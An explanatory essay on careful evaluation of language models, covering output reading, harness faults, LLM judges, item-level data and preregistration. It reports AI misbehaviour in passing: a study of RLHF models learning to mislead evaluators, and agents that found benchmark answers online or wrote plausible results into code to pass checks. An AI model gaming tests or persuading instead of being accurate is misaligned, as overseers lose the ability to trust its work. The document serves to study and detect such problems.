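Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The scores usually come from a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that this training makes models better at convincing people that their answers are right, but not more accurate. The paper described its setup as standard, which suggested that the finding applied to RLHF in general.

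In one task from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the model reads a long story and a question with two possible answers, then chooses A or B and argues for its choice. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work and reran the original code, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). At first their results matched the paper's, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly.

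Then they noticed that about 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. They also had not known that the model Wen and colleagues released as the starting point for RLHF already chose B 88.5% of the time. Accuracy alone could not show this, because a model that always answers A scores about 50% on a balanced test, the same as one that guesses at random. But anyone reading ten answers in a row would probably have noticed, since ten random guesses all agree only about once in 512 tries.

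The odd answers led Chandna and colleagues to the code that prepared the stories. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than an eighth of what the model could accept. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the longer version of the post, reports that GPT-4o judged 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories insufficient. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

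Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs. They also asked the model to reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (An appendix gives 36% and 70% for the new training, and the post doesn't explain the difference.)

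The critics overclaimed too. They write that the misleading pattern is "entirely due to" the missing story text. But they also ran a version with the new model and prompts in which the stories were again cut and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove the pattern even with the truncation restored. The critics did not test these two changes separately. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but truncation may produce the misleading pattern only in combination with the older model or prompts.

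The critics also left much of the original study untested. They did not repeat its experiments with human evaluators, whom the model had supposedly learned to mislead. They also did not retrain the model on the programming task, or use a reward model made specifically for the story task. The original code had truncated about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task. They had a small academic budget, and each of their runs with full stories took eight data-center GPUs about three days.

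The original authors stood by their claim. They replied that they had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model because real evaluators often have no time to check a long source, that truncation is common in training software, and that they never directly rewarded deception. Evaluators' lack of time is a reasonable defense of limiting the reward model, but it is no reason to shorten the stories shown to the model itself. According to the critics, the paper mentioned neither choice. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, pointed out that later papers cite the study as a natural example of misalignment. For the story task, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that with this model and these prompts, RLHF taught persuasion instead of accuracy when neither the model nor its grader could see most of the evidence.

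### How to read outputs

A small project can look for such faults with the following procedure:

1. Print several complete prompts exactly as the model received them, after the harness has applied its template and length limit. Put the raw output and the parsed answer beside each one. A story that stops in the middle of a sentence is obvious at this stage.
2. For each model, count how many outputs reached the length limit, how many the parser could not read, and how many were empty or refusals. Compare the typical lengths and the frequency of each answer.
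3. Remove the model names and scores, shuffle the outputs, and read a random sample of about 30 from each model. Judge each output before looking at its score.
4. Read the items on which the models' scores differ, in both directions, since these items produce the whole gap.
5. Record every fault and whether it lies in the model, the item or the harness. Then write a short program to search all the outputs for the same fault.
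6. Fix the harness, rescore or rerun every model with it, and report the results from before and after the fix.

In the earlier example of two models that disagreed on 32 HumanEval problems, this means reading 60 random outputs and 64 more from the disagreements. At two minutes each, that takes about four hours.

Hiding which model wrote each output helps because a reader who hopes that the fine-tuned model is better may forgive its mistakes. This may not work if the model is easy to recognize, for example because it has learned to open every answer with "let me reconsider." People also look harder for bugs after a disappointing result, and if they stop looking once the score improves, the search biases the result toward what they wanted. They can avoid this by deciding, before they see any scores, how many outputs to read.

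### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a researcher reads 30 random outputs and finds no faults. If a share f of all outputs is faulty, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − f)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

A researcher who reads 30 outputs and finds no faults can rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 10%. When no faults are found, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of outputs read.

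| Outputs read without a fault | Fault rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

On a test with only 164 items, the limit is slightly lower, but up to 14 outputs could still be faulty. If those faults all affected one model, they could explain the entire 13-problem loss in the Disposition Distillation rerun.

Large faults are much easier to find. The original model in that study solved 35 more problems under the higher limit, so the lower limit had probably spoiled at least 21% of its outputs. There is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a random sample of 30 outputs would miss a fault that common.

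A random sample that contains faults gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. Three faults in 30 outputs is compatible with a rate of about 3% to 26%, so the next step is to search all the outputs. The items on which the models differ cannot be used to estimate the rate, because they are not a random sample.

### What larger studies found in logs

Some of the best evidence that reading outputs is useful comes from tests of agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Each attempt produces a transcript of everything the agent wrote and did.

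In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking puzzles. The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts, then counted how often the patterns they had noticed appeared in the full set. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so the harness recorded them as wrong answers. Its low score on those attempts was therefore weak evidence of its ability.

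Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They used a language model to search some of the logs, and found problems that could push scores in either direction:

- In eight cases, agents on a web research test found the test's answers online.
- On two scientific tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the checks.
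- On three tests, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. This does not mean that the obstacle caused every one of those failures.
- On TAU-bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service, one agent's instructions contained examples taken from the test itself. The researchers discarded all of that agent's results, which they had already paid for.

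Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the same airline test closely and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer broke the policy that the agent had to follow. When they removed the 25 tasks, the rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task, averaged over 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They concluded that the test had understated the agents' capability by about half.

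The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The removed tasks were half of the test, so the two averages imply a success rate of only about 1.6% on them. Kirgis and colleagues had started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises an average whatever the reason for the failures. The agents' true capability is twice the original figure only if they would do as well on repaired versions of the 25 tasks as on the others. The errors are better established, since the researchers checked each task by hand and another team had independently found many of the same problems.

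Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that money spent on reading logs would be better spent on more test runs. They answer that a judge goes through a log only a few times, while an agent processes its growing history at every step. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, provide a step-by-step method with code examples, which reduces the setup work. There is less evidence on how much logs help an automated search for flawed tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that full transcripts increased the share of known flaws detected on one benchmark from 83.3% to 91.7%, with inconsistent results on another. Those percentages match 10 and 11 flaws out of 12, so the improvement may be a single flaw.

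### What reading misses

Reading individual outputs is a poor way to detect small changes in rates. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of answers that contain an invented fact from 10% to 15%. Someone who reads 30 answers from each model would expect to find about three with an invented fact from the original model and four or five from the fine-tuned one. Chance could easily produce or reverse a difference that small. Detecting the change with 80% power takes about 680 answers from each model.

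Other faults leave nothing unusual in the output text. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked the scoring behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's airline results without running any agent again. On 41 of the tasks, a general-purpose agent had scored 13 percentage points below an agent built for the test. But the test's code graded a conversation only if it ended in one of a few ways, and the general-purpose agent's conversations often ended differently. The code graded 51% of the general-purpose agent's attempts and 98% of the specialized agent's, and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the skipped attempts by the test's own rule, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

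Someone reading those transcripts would have seen ordinary conversations with a score of zero. Liu had to recalculate the scores and compare them with the recorded ones to find the fault. Reporting how many attempts the code had graded would have been a simpler way to notice the problem.

Most of the gain in the corrected scores came from tasks where the right outcome was to leave the airline's database unchanged, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. In all 23 newly passed attempts on these tasks, the agent had made the required change, so at least these were real successes that the leaderboard had counted as failures.

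Logs can also be wrong. The airline test replays the correct actions to calculate a score, and the leaderboard's software had stored these among the agent's own actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete correct sequence of actions. A person who read only these records would have credited the agent with work that the grader had done. Liu's audit at first overlooked 73 graded attempts in which the copied actions were in the middle of the record, and Liu later published a correction. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings but left the archived scores unchanged.

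### Checking an LLM judge against people

A project with thousands of outputs may need an LLM judge to read most of them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend refining the judge's instructions on one set of outputs and then comparing its verdicts with human labels on another. Using the same outputs for both would make the judge look better than it is, for the same reason that cross-validation overstated the cooking probe's performance.

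Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 outputs as faulty. The researcher labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs without seeing the verdicts, and finds faults in 40 of the flagged ones and 2 of the unflagged ones. The judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are faulty, is 80%. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, and it may seem to be 40 out of 42, or 95%. But the 50 unflagged outputs represent 900, so the judge probably missed about 36 faults altogether. The better estimate is

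recall = 80/(80 + 36) = 69%

Even this estimate is imprecise, because two faults in 50 unflagged outputs is compatible with a rate from about 1% to 13%, which puts recall between roughly 40% and 90%. Labeling more of the unflagged outputs would narrow the range. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand only the logs that their tool had flagged, which measures precision but does not show how many problems the tool missed. AISI also used a language model to label messages, and accepted its labels without checking them.

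A judge's rate of agreement with human labels can be misleading when one label is much more common. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, a judge that calls everything acceptable agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but finds none of the faulty outputs.

When comparing two models, the researcher should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. A judge that is right 85% of the time overall can still create a false gain if most of its errors favor one model, as in the Disposition Distillation study, where the judge gave higher scores to cautious wording. The human labels also need checking, which two people can do by labeling the same outputs independently. If they often disagree, the instructions are probably too vague for a judge to follow.

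### Releasing item-level data

Other people can check results this way only if they have the outputs. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should by default publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

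One of its examples is a test from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers sorted about 1,000 of these items into three groups by which models tended to get them right. If the test measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on which animal was the correct answer, but they largely did. One group contained only items whose answer was "sheep", another contained nearly all of the "wolf" items, and the third contained mostly "mouse" and "cat" items. Some models apparently scored well on certain items because they tended to name particular animals. As with the model that always chose the same letter, the overall accuracy did not reveal this.

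Item-level data can also reveal faulty questions. If the models that do best on the rest of a test tend to get one question wrong, that question may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. The OpenEval team found such questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Their analysis used 66 models, so a project with two models cannot repeat it alone, but the project can add its responses to a shared collection.

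The main objection to publishing items and answers is that it makes contamination of later models more likely. The proposal's suggested remedies are to keep some items private, give access only to approved researchers, or delay publication. These measures matter most for new tests. HumanEval's problems and solutions are already public, so releasing answers from two more models adds little risk.

The other objection is that publishing the responses takes extra work. Researchers do not need to run the models again, but someone has to convert, check and upload the files. A small project cannot provide the continuing effort needed to maintain a shared collection, but publishing its own results is much easier. If two models each answer the 164 HumanEval problems once, the data fit in a table of 328 rows, with columns for the prompt, raw output, parsed answer, score and whether the output reached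 the length limit.

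## Small projects that fixed their limits and decision rules in advance

A limit set before a run applies whatever the result, while a researcher who describes limits after seeing the outputs can be swayed by whether the result is welcome. For example, if a fine-tuned coding model passes eight HumanEval problems and the original passes three, a researcher hoping for a gain may write that the score more than doubled. If the numbers were reversed, the same researcher might say that both scores are too low to compare.

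### What a limitations section misses

Language researchers usually write about limitations after they have their results. ACL Rolling Review, a shared review system for conferences in the field, rejects papers that lack a section titled "Limitations". Authors can't use the section to introduce new results. It was optional before December 2023.

In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the statements in 16,067 limitations sections from papers at two leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section before the conferences began requiring one in late 2022, and 97.8% had one at the first conference with the requirement. The share of sections that mention a limited scope, such as testing only small models, rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues don't attribute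 this rise to the requirement, because large language models spread through the field at the same time.

The rule clearly made authors write the sections, but the study did not compare them with the claims in the rest of each paper, so it can't show whether the claims became narrower. Some sections also used soft wording. When authors followed a limitation with a different kind of statement, it was a plan for future work 40.2% of the time, compared with the 32.8% expected if the statements had been in random order. In 90 papers from 2025, the section contained no explicit limitation. Some of these papers only proposed extending the work to other cases, without admitting that they had left those cases out.

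Researchers who write down the limits before running an experiment can still change the design, for example by adding a second model family if "we test one model family" looks too weak. They also can't pick the limitations that do the least damage to a result they like. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, asks whether a record of the original plan helps readers beyond a full account of what the researcher finally did. For a plain scope limit it may not, since anyone can see that a paper tested one model. But readers can't tell from the final methods whether the researcher chose a minimum score, such as 5% or 10%, before or after seeing the scores.

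No published study appears to have tested directly whether writing limitations in advance leads to narrower claims, so the case for doing so rests on argument and a few examples. To test it, researchers could randomly assign projects to have their limitations written before or after the run, then have readers who don't know the assignment compare the claims with the evidence. Psychologists have proposed a similar practice, a statement of "constraints on generality" in each paper, but authors would normally write it after seeing the results. SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017) points out that these authors would still want to promote their work as general, even though overstating its generality makes it more likely to be contradicted later.

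### How to write a limit in advance

A scope limit names what the study covers and rules out claims about the rest:

"We will train only Qwen3-0.6B and test it only on HumanEval, so whatever the result, we will make no claims about other models or other kinds of programming."

The sentence takes a minute to write, but it helps only if the researcher later checks the title and abstract against it, because claims usually become broader there.

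A measurement floor rules out comparisons between scores that are too low:

"If neither model passes at least 8 of the 164 problems, we will not interpret the difference between them."

On a multiple-choice test, the floor should be above the score from guessing. With four options and 100 questions, guessing gives 25% on average with a standard error of 4.3 points, so a floor two standard errors above that is about 34%.

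Random guessing is sometimes too low a baseline. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran an automatic search for better prompts for a 14-billion-parameter model on a test about aging. The two best prompts scored 54.0% and 54.5%, about 34 points above the model's ordinary setting. But giving the most successful single answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. This comparison was not one of their formal tests, and they added it as a hypothesis in the plan for their next study. A floor based on the best constant answer would have ruled out a claim of real improvement from the start.

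A named inconclusive outcome says which results will leave the question open:

"If the 95% interval for the gain includes both zero and 6 points, we will report that the study could not tell whether the training helps."

Together with two other rules, this covers every possible result. If the whole interval is above zero, the researcher reports a gain, and if it is all below 6 points, they report that any gain is smaller than that. (An interval from 1 to 4 points meets both conditions and means a small gain.)

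Writing down this outcome can also reveal a weak design before the researcher pays for the runs. In the earlier example with three training seeds, the combined uncertainty was about ±8 points, so any measured gain between −2 and +8 would be inconclusive, including the 6 points the researcher hopes to find.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) allowed three verdicts, which were a pass, a clean negative, and a "cap" for an inconclusive test. Each cap had to state which check had failed and what would fix it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points on variants of school mathematics problems as "UNCLEAR", because its plan had required 8.25. The plan for *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) named the null outcome as the more publishable one, which reduces the temptation to avoid it.

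### A template for one person

*Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers*, a blog post from April 2026, offers a plan that fits in one short file. Its example is an experiment that compresses a model by keeping only 16 directions in its weights. The hypothesis is that choosing these directions separately for each task gives at least 15% less error than using one shared set. The table shows the main parts of the plan and how each might look for the coding study.

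| Part | Example in the template | Possible version for the coding study |
|---|---|---|
| Primary metric | Error in the compressed weights, averaged over 24 combinations of layer, weight type and precision | HumanEval problems passed, averaged over five training seeds |
| Pass threshold | Error below 0.85 times that of the shared set | At least 12 more problems than the original model |
| Stopping criterion | Any pairing of layer and weight type does worse than with the shared set | More than 5% of either model's answers reach the length limit |
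| Negative controls | Random directions; directions learned from code but used on mathematics | Training on the same exercises with the solutions shuffled |
| Random baseline | Best of ten sets of random directions | Best of ten repeat runs of the original model |
| Seeds | 42, 137 and 271 | Five numbers listed in the file |
| File hash | A fingerprint of the finished plan | The same |

A result counts as a success only if it clears the threshold, the negative controls do clearly worse, and the method beats the random baseline by more than 10%. The template also includes a positive control, in which the uncompressed model goes through the same evaluation and should show almost no error. If the controls behave unexpectedly, the researcher has to write "inconclusive" and redesign the experiment.

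Taking the best of ten random attempts makes the baseline stricter. If the attempts follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. The stricter baseline partly accounts for the researcher's luck in finding a method that seems to work. The baseline also has to be stable, which took 1,000 samples instead of 100, although the example file still budgets for 100.

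The example's stopping criterion is probably too strict. It covers 12 pairings of layer and weight type, and a bad result on any one of them ends the experiment. If noise gave each pairing a 5% chance of looking worse, and these chances were independent, a method that helps on every pairing would still fail 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% of the time. A stopping criterion works better for faults that make the data useless, such as a failed positive control.

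In *How To Properly Preregister A Study*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2017) give a test for what else belongs in the file. The researcher imagines a skeptical reader and writes down every choice that reader might suspect them of changing to get a better result. For a language model, these include the length limit, the temperature and the rule for parsing answers. "We will score an output with no function in it as wrong" is a better rule than "we will exclude failed outputs", which lets the researcher decide later what counts as failed. The background and the reasons for the hypothesis can stay out, because a long plan makes it harder for readers to tell planned from unplanned analyses. The three also consider the planned analysis more important than the prediction, so a researcher with no idea what will happen can still register a question. Vaccaro's form for experiments with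 AI agents, described earlier, is a longer alternative.

The template's author estimates that the first plan takes 30 minutes to write and later ones take 10 minutes each. This doesn't include time for the extra runs a plan may require. In the coding study, for example, training on shuffled solutions with five seeds would double the number of training runs.

*Part E Pivot* (2026), by the same author, also applies the method to the author's own idea of extending a compression technique from a model's short-term memory of the text to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. The idea failed the criteria in the plan, and the author published it as a failure.

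### Proving the date of a plan

The template protects the plan with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a 64-character string called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The author stores the hash in the plan, and the experiment's code recomputes it before each run and stops if the two don't match.

The hash check catches careless edits, but an author who lowers the pass threshold after seeing the results can run the script again and paste in the new hash, and the check will pass. The post says that a solo researcher doesn't need a public registry. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a reminder of what they planned, but without a registry, other people have no reason to believe the plan's date.

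Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) explains that a date in someone's own records doesn't prove that a file existed by then, because anyone can write a false date, so someone else has to hold the record. *Preregistration*, an online guide, therefore advises against hosting a plan oneself and recommends a read-only, time-stamped copy in a registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. A researcher who wants to keep the plan private at first can publish only its hash and release the file later. Krägeloh, Bartholomew and Medvedev (2026), in *Quantum-resistant timestamping for open science*, give non-technical instructions for time-stamping with a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite.

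A project whose only evidence of preregistration is its own records can disclose that. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) calls its predictions preregistered but adds that the timestamps and hashes are local, not from an outside registry.

Even a trustworthy date doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* calls this PRARKing, for "pre-registering after results are known", and warns that it is easy to hide. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that someone could also register several plans and mention only the one that fits the results. Deriving the random seeds from the hash of the registered plan is a partial remedy. If other people can reproduce the outputs with those seeds, the outputs must have come after the final version of the plan. The researcher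 could still have run an earlier trial with other seeds. Brain-imaging researchers have used a similar method to link scans to their plans.

### Twelve small models below the floor

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store more parameters without using more per token. *Below the Measurement Floor* (Kantamneni, 2026) compares how well the two designs perform in very small models when both use the same number of parameters per token.

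The study used one laptop with 18 GB of memory and took about a month. The dense model had 34.7 million parameters. The MoE model had 63 million and also used 34.7 million per token. Training each design with two learning rates (the size of the training steps) and three seeds gave 12 models. The plan required a difference of at least 4 points on one test, or 2 points on average, to keep the MoE design in contention. It named four outcomes and gave each a probability:

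- The dense model is better (0.31).
- The answer depends on the learning rate (0.22).
- The MoE model is better with a suitable learning rate (0.18).
- The scores are too low to tell (0.17).

Kantamneni planned four tests but dropped GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under a rule in the plan that excluded it if the models were too weak to produce usable answers. On the other three tests, all 36 scores fell below their floors. The largest difference between any two conditions was 0.63 points, between two learning rates for the dense model. The largest difference between the two designs was 0.34 points.

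Kantamneni reported the fourth outcome, under the title already written for it, and warned that the result does not favor either design or apply to larger models or longer training. The measurement floors seem to have prevented the overclaim that MoE models match dense ones at this size.

The planning was weaker than the reporting. The four probabilities add up to 0.88, although Kantamneni says that a plan should name every possible outcome. Either the plan left out an outcome with the remaining 0.12, or nobody checked the sum. This did not affect the verdict, but it suggests that the probabilities received little thought.

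A more serious problem is that the design probably could not have answered the question. The lab had earlier scores from models at least as large, trained on the same mix of data:

| Test | Score from guessing | Floor | Earlier dense model (50 million parameters) | Earlier MoE model (63 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 27% | 27.4% | 29.0% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 28% | 24.0% | 23.0% |
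| WinoGrande | 50% | 54% | 49.6% | 47.5% |

Both earlier models had scored below the floors on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, and only slightly above the floor on MMLU. The closest published comparison, which used models with 38 million active parameters, had found an average difference of 0.69 points, far below the 4 points in the decision rule. A probability of 0.17 for "too low to tell" therefore looks much too small. Training and testing one model of each design first might have saved most of the month. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* included such a check, which cost $8.76, and its plan for the main experiment came only after the models had passed.

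The rule could also have discarded a large difference, because it counted a test only if both designs cleared its floor. If one design had scored 40% on MMLU and the other 25%, the plan would have ignored the comparison. It is safer to ignore a comparison only when both scores are below the floor.

Validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, might have worked better because it can separate models that are all close to guessing on benchmarks. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, compared dense and MoE models of 15 to 21 million parameters on a single consumer graphics card. Over three seeds, the MoE model's loss was 0.0758 lower (standard deviation 0.0021) than that of a dense model using about the same number of parameters per token. A dense model with the same total number of parameters did slightly better than the MoE model. Kantamneni's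 dense model had a lower loss than the MoE model, by 0.388. Wael trained on simple stories and used about 40 times as many tokens, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Neither result shows which design would do better on MMLU.

The MMLU scores in Kantamneni's study average about 23%, roughly five standard errors below chance, and hardly vary between the 12 models. This could happen if the models chose the same letter for nearly every question. Counting how often they chose each letter would show whether they did.

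Kantamneni published the study on a personal website. AI agents in 30 roles ran the work, and only the lab's own reviewers checked it before release. The numbers above are plausible for such small models, but nobody outside the project has confirmed them.

### Corrections to a quantization study

Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. In August 2026, a researcher posted a plan on the forum LessWrong to test whether this changes how often a model tries to leave unpleasant conversations or expresses distress. The researcher had built the experiment at home in two or three days. It was designed for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at its original 16 bits and at 8, 4 and 3 bits.

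The primary endpoint (the measure that would decide the main claim) was how often the model used a tool to end a conversation out of refusal or aversion. With 154 test conversations and ten samples of each, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 13 percentage points or more. The plan described the distress scores, which came from an LLM judge, as secondary and too imprecise to detect small changes. It also included a rule for excluding models that quantization had broken, which removed the 3-bit version.

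The rate of leaving, the primary endpoint, showed no detectable change, falling by 1.1 points at 8 bits and 0.4 at 4 bits. But at 4 bits the judge's frustration score rose by 0.9 on a ten-point scale, and the usual outcome flipped in 22.2% of the test conversations, compared with 9.6% expected by chance. The flips went in both directions, so they left the average almost unchanged. The author reported the rise in frustration as suggestive only because the plan had already given it that status, but without the plan could easily have presented it as the main finding.

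The null result surprised the author, who then ran a check with another model, SmolLM3. The software rejected every version of it as broken, even the unquantized one. The author read the transcripts and found that the loop detector had mistaken reasonable behavior for a malfunction. In the distress test, the simulated user repeats the same rejection word for word, and SmolLM3 had reasonably repeated its answer. The author changed the rule so that the detector counts a loop only when a model gives the same answer to at least three different messages.

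This led to a wider audit, in which a language model compared the registered plan with the analysis code. The code had counted flips using a classifier's labels, but the plan called for counting them by recorded use of the exit tool. Fixing this raised the share at 4 bits from 22.2% to 31.8%, with 12.6% expected by chance. The main analysis had also mistakenly included eight harmless control conversations, and removing them reduced the number of items from 162 to 154. The corrections changed none of the main conclusions.

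These errors could be found only by comparing the code with the plan. The plan did not prevent them, however, and the author looked for faults only after a disappointing result. If the exit rate had risen as expected, the author might not have looked. The author also never ran the planned control, which would have tested SmolLM3 at the same four levels of precision, and replaced it with a different experiment on the same model after the main result was known. The replacement found a change of 6.1 points at 4 bits, which shows that the software can detect a shift in the exit rate, but it is weaker evidence than the planned control would have been.

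A later check used a Google model that earlier research had found to be emotionally unstable. Its frustration score was 6.75, compared with 1.20 for the Qwen model, and the author described the gap as about nine times a "pre-stated" threshold of 0.60. The author acknowledges in a footnote that nobody can verify that the threshold came before the results, because both entered the project's public history in the same commit (a saved set of changes). This hardly matters here, since any threshold up to 5.5 would have given the same answer, but with a closer result readers would have had to take the author's word for it.

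The author then registered a second study with better safeguards. The distress test needed revision because the Qwen model had rarely shown any frustration, but repeated revision could turn into a search for the desired result. So the author set five targets for the range of scores beforehand and tuned the test only on the unquantized model, so that tuning could not reveal the effect of quantization. The first version missed two targets and the second met all five. The author published both outcomes.

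### Changing a plan openly

Most plans need changes. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* argues that a deviation can make a test weaker or stronger, and that some deviations make the conclusions more valid. Keeping a faulty loop detector just because it was in the plan would have had no benefit. But according to *Best Laid Plans*, most deviations in psychology are reported unsystematically or not at all.

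What a change does to a result depends mainly on what the researcher had seen when making it.

| What the researcher had seen | Example | How to report the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the affected run | The model's provider rejects the planned temperature setting | As confirmatory, with the amendment |
| The result, but the fix makes the code match the plan | The item pool falls from 162 to 154 | As confirmatory, with the old and new figures |
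| The result, and the plan itself changes | A new definition of a loop | Under both rules, with the new one labeled exploratory |
| The result, which suggested a new measure | How often the model repeats an answer | As exploratory now and confirmatory in the next study |

The following steps keep such changes visible:

1. Leave the original plan as it is and add a dated amendment.
2. State the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change.
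3. List the results already seen. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* does this in a table of public commits, with a column for the runs that each one preceded.
4. Publish the amendment before running or recalculating anything that it affects, and never in the same commit as the results.
5. If the data already exist, calculate the result under both rules.
6. Put every deviation in the paper, even those that made no difference. *PreReg* provides a ready-made form.

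*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) lists six deviations from its plan, including one discovered only after the results were in, when it was too late to amend the plan. With 50 or fewer training examples, one of the models learned nothing, probably because the software skipped all four of its training steps. Its answers were 99 to 100% identical to those of an untrained model. The plan had no check for this, though comparing a few answers from before and after training would have revealed the problem.

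A study can also lose its confirmatory status because of a missed step. Xu and Chen registered the last of their four studies on OSF but failed to commit a set of hashes before the first model call of the replication stage. They noted the lapse only after they knew the results, so they reported everything in that study as descriptive. Without the hashes, readers could not check that the inputs had stayed the same.

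For a small project, an amendment can be as short as this:

"Amendment 1, dated March 14, raises the length limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens because 6 of the original model's 20 practice answers were cut off. We have seen those 20 answers and their scores, but nothing from HumanEval. The pass threshold is still 12 problems."

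## Tests of how far preregistration limits selective results

Preregistration can limit selective reporting only if researchers could otherwise choose among different results. In language model experiments they often can, because trying another prompt or model takes minutes.

### How much the choices matter

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, mentioned earlier, combined every option for six choices:

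- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- three anchor distances (high, medium or low)
- three ways of presenting the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the question, or in passing)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep or remove)

This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 combinations. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index that the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1995. Vaccaro does not print the formula, but in its original form it is

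index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. If the anchors are 100 and 500 and the median estimates are 220 and 380, the index is 160/400 = 0.4. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the 2,430 combinations, the index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, where they moved by more than the anchor did. A researcher who tested all nine models and reported only three could choose among 84 sets of three.

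Some of this spread reflects real differences between models, such as when one shows anchoring and another doesn't. The simulation does not separate these differences from the effects of wording or from sampling noise, and it has no correct answer to compare the results with.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied social science projects that use language models to label texts and then test a hypothesis on the labels. For example, a model labels sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and the researcher tests whether the Conservatives' manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour's. Baumann and colleagues ran 2,361 such tests with labels from people, which served as the reference, and again with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts for each task. They counted an error when a model's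 labels led to a different conclusion than the reference labels about whether there was a significant effect, or about its direction.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 31% | 44% | 10% | 42% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
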